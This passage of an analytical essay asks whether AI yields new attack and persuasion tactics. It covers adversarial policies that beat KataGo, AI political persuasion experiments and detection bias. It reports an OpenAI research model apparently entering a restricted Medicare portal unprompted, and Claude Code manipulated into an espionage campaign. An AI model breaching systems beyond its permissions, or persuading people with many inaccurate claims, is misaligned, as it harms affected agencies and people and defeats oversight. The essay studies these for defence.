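Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 46%. That is encouraging, but nobody tried the second set of puzzles without studying first, so it may just have been easier. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. One found the right move in an early puzzle where the idea was to gain space on the board instead of winning back lost material, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle of the same kind. Institutions' routines could similarly make it harder to adopt unfamiliar ideas.

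People may also learn an idea and later lose it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) gave people a points game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. They ran 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had already learned the game. Players in later generations saw the scores of five earlier players and chose one to copy.

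Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the best strategy. People learned it in all 15 groups that began with programs, and in nine of those groups they kept it through the last generation, long after the programs had been removed. About 87% of participants copied the highest scorer available. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's idea can change human practice if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better.

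Victims of an attack are at a disadvantage on the last two counts. A Go player can lose a thousand practice games without harm, read the full record of each, and explore the program's alternatives. A bank sees only part of what an attacker did, perhaps only once, and the attacker has no reason to explain it. Criminals are much more like Brinkmann's participants, because they can see which method brings in the most money and copy it.

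Defenders can get closer to the Go player's position by running the AI themselves, as Mozilla did when it searched Firefox for flaws. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI strategies, notes that models can now explain their reasoning in English, which makes it easier to learn from them. But defenders also need to know how to counter a tactic. A Go player who understands a strong move can both use it and prepare for it, whereas a bank gains little from being able to clone voices.

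### A weakness that Go programs could not unlearn

An AI can also find a tactic against another AI, which people can then use. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker got a weakened version of KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found a quite different one.

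The new attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although the attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Restricting access to AI would not stop people from using a tactic they can carry out from memory.

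KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table shows how often the defended programs lost when they used 65,536 search steps before each move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human.

| Defence | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
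|---|---|
| Training on examples of the ring attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

After nine rounds of training, the final program beat every earlier attacker almost every time. But each new attacker found another version of the ring, with a different size or a different group of stones inside it. Human players find all these versions about equally easy to answer, and can explain the defence to a novice. The programs seem to have learned the particular examples but not the general rule, which is to check whether a ring of stones can itself be captured.

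The program that had trained on examples also had an unrelated weakness. It would give away two stones for no reason, which let the attacker revive a group that had seemed dead. An attacker exploiting this won 91% of games when the program searched only 512 steps.

More search helps, at least against some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account, describes an attack that won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps but only 27% when it searched 16 times as many. Learning to stop a known attack also took fairly little computing. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But no later defence appears to have held against newly trained attackers.

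In the queue model, each defence stopped one tactic but barely raised the share of new tactics that existing defences already covered. The model was a game with a few simple rules, and the defences addressed only one kind of mistake. Adding defences this way resembles patching memory errors one by one instead of moving to a memory-safe language. Banks that rely on AI to detect fraud should worry about this result more than banks that rely on a rule, such as calling back to verify a request.

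Wang's team could practise on an exact copy of the defender that never changed, an advantage that criminals often lack. Nobody can rehearse a fraud on a bank's staff millions of times. But a criminal who can download a fraud detector, or test messages against a spam filter without limit, has much the same advantage. Banks can reduce it by keeping their detectors private, limiting repeated attempts and changing the system when somebody seems to be probing it.

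### Persuasion by volume

Researchers have to measure persuasion by comparing what people believe before and after it is attempted, because there is no equivalent of a Go program's estimate of who is winning. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 76,977 adults in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each talked by text with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues.

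The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

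To learn what made the models persuasive, the team told them to use various strategies from research on human persuasion. Giving lots of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which casts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to personal information added less than one point.

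Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The most persuasive versions made 22 such claims per conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than the reason these versions were persuasive.

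The researchers also had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about six points to nine, roughly level with that of a much larger commercial model. This kind of search could in principle discover a manipulative technique that nobody designed, but in these experiments the replies it picked mainly contained more claims.

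Human experts can recognise this method but can't match it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people who tried, for money, to persuade strangers about the same political issues. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the issues and had researched them in advance.

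| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

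The AI had written 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from piling up evidence, an old method that it can carry out much faster than a person can type. This is strong evidence that speed can matter a great deal even when the method is familiar.

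The limits reduced the AI's effect by about 30%, from 13.8 points to 9.6. A messaging service could impose similar limits without judging whether an argument was honest. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once. People running their own websites could also ignore the limits.

These experiments were not designed to test whether labels, warnings or practice help people resist. There is no sign yet that people are starting to discount convincing arguments as AI gets better at making them, as optimists expect they will. In the later experiments, which included models from 2026, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, at least as much as in the 2025 experiments. That is weak evidence, because the models and the comparison groups also changed. A proper test would expose the same people to persuasive AI over several months,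 explain the method to only some of them, and check whether they became better at rejecting false claims or merely harder to convince of anything.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and many donors are glad to have given. Nobody has shown that AI has a similar advantage in persuading people to give their savings to scammers.

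### An espionage campaign and a health portal

Real attacks are harder to interpret than experiments, because the public usually hears about them from an organisation with a stake in how they are perceived. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own investigators identified. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that a group that Anthropic judged to be working for the Chinese state had manipulated Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, into carrying out 80–90% of the work. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that it got into only a small number of them.

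The campaign followed the usual stages of an intrusion, from studying the targets to collecting data to steal, but the spies did unusually little of the work themselves. If they really did only 10–20% of it, the same number of people could attack five to ten times as many organisations. That would strain defenders even if they already knew how to stop each step.

The 2026 breach of an Australian government website is stranger because the intruder was OpenAI's own research model. On June 18, the model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Coker (2026) reports in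 *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the model did reach some non-public files.

The agency therefore waited 84 days for OpenAI's warning, six times as long as intruders typically went unnoticed in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government made the breach public about two weeks after hearing of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well.

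During those months, other agencies could not learn from the case or check whether the same thing had happened to them. This mattered because the model may also have compromised three other government systems, as Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

Getting into a restricted website is an old kind of attack. The newer part is that apparently no person had picked Medicare as a target. Criminals who steal data often reveal the theft by demanding a ransom or trying to sell the data. A research model has no reason to do either, so its victims may depend on the developer to notice and tell them.

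Developers can at least review records of what their models did. Anthropic could spot the spies because they used its service. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no such records with the developer, and its victims would have to find the intrusion themselves.

### How much has been new in kind

The clearest examples of new methods come from subjects with exact rules, where a program can try an enormous number of ideas and find out immediately which ones work. These examples include AlphaGo's moves, the ring attack and the cryptographic weaknesses that AI found in 2026.

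So far, the attacks on institutions have been new mainly in their speed, their scale or how little human direction they needed. The same is true of persuasion in the experiments. Investigators found a similar pattern in software, where AI has uncovered many more flaws but no new class of flaw. Judging by the available evidence, an institution that used existing precautions properly and quickly would stop most of the added threat from AI.

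One reason for the difference may be that tactics for persuading people are slow to test. KataGo can play one practice game after another without waiting for anyone, but a persuasive model needs conversations with real people and evidence of whether they worked. Hackenburg's team trained its model for choosing replies on 56,283 conversations. A popular chatbot could collect that many very quickly, although its operator would still have to measure whether people had changed their minds or their behaviour. If slow testing is the main obstacle, new methods of manipulation could appear without a great advance in the models.

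### Tactics missing from the record

The record of attacks contains only those that somebody noticed, and people are more likely to notice methods they already know. If new methods make up a share s of all attacks, and investigators notice a share a of the new ones and b of the familiar ones, new methods make up

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

of the record. Suppose a fifth of attacks use new methods, and investigators notice 10% of those but 80% of the rest. New methods will then make up only 3% of the record. If their true share doubles to 40% while the chance of noticing them falls to 3%, their share of the record drops to 2.4%. An institution relying on the record would conclude that new methods were becoming rarer.

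Investigators can also misclassify what they notice. A bank that loses money to an unfamiliar kind of persuasion may file the case under investment fraud because its form has no better category. Manipulation of opinions is even easier to miss, since the victims lose no money and may feel they made up their own minds.

Biologists have a partial solution for counting animals they can't see, which is to compare two independent searches. Suppose one team of investigators finds 30 attacks and another finds 20, with ten on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's attacks, so it probably found about a third of all attacks, which puts the total at about

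30 × 20 / 10 = 60

The two teams together found 40 attacks, so about 20 remain unnoticed. This estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently and all attacks are about equally easy to find. Teams that use the same detection software will tend to miss the same attacks, which makes the estimate too low. Teams should ideally use different kinds of evidence. For example, one could trace unexplained losses while the other studies attackers' servers. Even then, the estimate won't include attacks that leave no trace in either place.

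People can miss a weakness even when they have complete records. Go professionals had trained with superhuman programs for about five years before Wang and colleagues published the ring attack. A program trained solely to beat KataGo discovered it. Several rival programs had the same flaw, and an amateur could have exploited it in any of them.
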